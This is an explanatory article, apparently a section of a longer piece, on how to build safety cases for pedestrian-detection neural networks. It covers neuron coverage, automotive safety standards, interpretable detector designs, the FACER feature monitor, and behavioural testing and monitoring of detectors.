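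### A warning from neuron coverage

Neuron coverage is another internal measurement that researchers have proposed as evidence about tests. It borrows from ordinary software, where testers record how much of a program's code their tests run, because a line that never runs could contain an undetected fault. For a neural network, the corresponding measure is

coverage = neurons that exceed a threshold in at least one test / all neurons

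The analogy has a weakness, because a network can fail when neurons that each work normally are active in an unusual combination. Suppose a detector has one head neuron and one leg neuron, and it misses people when only the head neuron is active. One photograph of a person in full view activates both neurons, so coverage is 100%. If the test set contains nobody with hidden legs, the failure still goes undetected.

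Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) checked the idea in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They generated test images designed to increase coverage. Higher coverage was associated with fewer detected defects, less natural images and a stronger bias towards particular predicted classes.

The result concerns one family of measures and one way of generating images, so it doesn't rule out other uses of internal measurements. But neuron coverage had a plausible rationale and still did badly when researchers compared it with actual defects. The measurements of leg channels also have a plausible rationale, but nobody has yet compared them with actual defects.

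### What the standards require

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, covers malfunctions such as software bugs and broken hardware. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as built but aren't good enough for the situation. It calls the weakness in the system a "functional insufficiency" and the condition in the environment that exposes it a "triggering condition". If a detector relies on legs to recognize pedestrians, that reliance would be the insufficiency, and a parked car that hides a pedestrian's legs would be a triggering condition.

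Under ISO 21448, developers must define acceptance criteria, such as an acceptable accident rate, and derive requirements for components such as the detector. They must also look for unknown triggering conditions and reduce the risk from those they find. Sensitivity analysis could help them look for these conditions, but Gauerhof notes that the standard's appendix on machine learning offers only initial guidance.

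ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Gauerhof, who worked from a draft, describes a set of safety-related properties compatible with the two older standards. UL 4600 covers automated vehicles, with machine learning as one of many components, and treats the safety case as the most important document developers produce.

Feifel (2025) reports in *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks* that existing safety standards don't require a network to be interpretable. This may not hold for ISO/PAS 8800, which Feifel still describes as under development. Neither Feifel's nor Gauerhof's account of the standards mentions a requirement for evidence from hidden layers. A manufacturer can still include such evidence but has to show why it is relevant.

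### Detectors designed for inspection

Feifel argues that developers should build detectors whose hidden layers have a defined purpose, instead of trying to interpret them after training. Feifel, Bonarens and Köster gave an early version of this idea in *Reevaluating the Safety Impact of Inherent Interpretability on Deep Neural Networks*. They took it partly from DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, under which developers trace each general requirement through more detailed ones to the source code. A network's learned weights can't be traced this way, because no programmer wrote them to meet a particular requirement.

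Their detector, like that of Xiang and colleagues, compares the features at every position with learned prototypes. It has four prototypes, each representing the centre of a pedestrian, and the score is higher when the features are close to them. The researchers wrote six detailed requirements, for example that the score must come from an interpretable process, and linked each to specific parts of the network or its code. The layers that calculate the features remained as hard to interpret as in any other detector.

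The new detector had a miss rate of 13.78% on the "reasonable" pedestrians in CityPersons, compared with 11.00% for the detector it was based on. The researchers consider a simplified version of the original detector a fairer comparison. That version had a higher miss rate than the new detector, given as 15.52% in the paper's text and 14.90% in a table. Interpretability therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

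The evidence that the detector met its requirements is weaker. It consists mainly of plots showing that the features of detected pedestrians lie near the prototypes and background features lie further away. Missed pedestrians and false alarms could also lie near a prototype, so a short distance doesn't guarantee a correct result. Feifel and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing safety argument still needs measurable results from tests linked to the requirements.

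In his dissertation, Feifel found that the pedestrians closest to each prototype shared no obvious characteristic. He therefore built a second kind of detector around concepts that people already use, such as head, torso, arm and leg. Training pulls the features of each body part towards a vector for that part and pushes the background away. The distances for legs and background were clearly separate in this detector, but overlapped heavily in a similar one without this training.

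Detection changed much less. The table gives the share of pedestrians that each detector missed in computer-generated street scenes, at two permitted rates of false alarms. "Unrelated" false alarms are those not near any person.

| Distance and permitted false alarms | Without body-part concepts | With body-part concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 24 m, one per image | 1.73% | 1.92% |
| 24 to 48 m, one per image | 0.90% | 1.38% |
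| Up to 24 m, 0.1 unrelated per image | 2.26% | 2.06% |
| 24 to 48 m, 0.1 unrelated per image | 1.14% | 1.33% |

The detector with the better-organised hidden layer missed more people in three of the four comparisons. The differences are small, and one pair of detectors can't establish a general rule. But the comparison shows that a large improvement in an internal measurement can leave the miss rate almost unchanged, so a safety case can't use the internal measurement as a substitute for the miss rate.

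The figures also exclude anyone more than half hidden by objects or other people. Feifel regards clearly visible pedestrians within braking distance as the most critical, and that is a reasonable starting point. But a safety case that used only these figures would provide little evidence about people behind parked cars.

The design has practical advantages that a miss rate doesn't measure. If the detector misses a woman behind a car, an engineer can check whether it recognised her head and torso. If it did, the problem is in the step that draws the box, and if it didn't, the training data may contain too few partly hidden people. The detector can also discard boxes in which it recognised no body part.

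### A monitor that uses hidden features

Gauerhof, who worked on the leg experiment with Burton, covers the hidden layers in her own safety case with the goal that the learned features are sufficient for the detector's task. But she warns against relying only on methods that match hidden features to concepts. A network can represent a body part consistently and still perform badly, for instance because nobody defined the part precisely or because the training data included partly obscured examples that no requirement covered.

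Gauerhof and her co-authors also developed FACER, a small additional network that raises an alarm if the main network's hidden features look abnormal. Developers can train it without changing the main network. The researchers tested it on three collections of small images with eight types of noise. After training on mild noise, it also detected stronger noise, and after training on several types, it detected some that were not in its training data.

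FACER avoids much of the difficulty with relevance because nobody has to name a channel or explain what it does. Engineers can count how often the alarm is right or wrong, as they would for any other component. But a pedestrian behind a parked car is a common sight in a city, so the network's hidden-layer features may look normal even when the detector misses her. Results for noisy images of house numbers and animals don't show whether the monitor would raise an alarm in that case.

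### Testing and monitoring behaviour

The case for relying on behaviour is that a missed pedestrian is a failure whatever happened in the hidden layers. Engineers can count misses without deciding what a channel represents, and they can compare detectors that have different designs.

Behavioural tests can also reveal patterns. Gauerhof and her co-authors collected missed pedestrians and false alarms from a set of driving videos, focused on errors that recurred through a sequence, and looked for what these errors had in common. They identified ten categories of error, and developers could then add training images for these categories. The analysis required only the videos and the detector's outputs.

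Which detector appears better can depend on which failures engineers count. Feifel compared two versions of his basic detector on real street images. On the usual benchmark, the first missed 9.6% of pedestrians and the second 10.9%, averaged over several rates of false alarms. When he counted only clearly visible people within 24 metres and only unrelated false alarms, the first missed 2.61% and the second 1.56%. This better choice of what to count reversed the ranking without any analysis of feature maps.

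*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* treats tests against the requirements as essential, partly because they show whether the internal properties that engineers chose to measure matter. But it doesn't consider them sufficient, because a car will meet conditions that weren't in any test set. It recommends that manufacturers keep collecting evidence after release, restrict or withdraw the system if an assumption proves false, and check that each update doesn't make something else worse.

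The same paper suggests simplifying the task where possible. If a car had to stop for any obstacle in its path, human or not, it would matter less whether the camera recognised a person. Manufacturers can also limit the streets and conditions in which the system operates.

Monitoring reveals some failures only after the car has met them on a public road, where pedestrians bear the risk. A camera detector that misses a person may also leave no sign of the error, so the manufacturer needs a second source of information. For example, if a laser scanner detects a person-sized object and the camera detector doesn't, the car can save the images for an engineer to inspect. If parked cars hide the person's legs in many of these images, the manufacturer has found the weakness and begun to collect the photographs its test set lacked.
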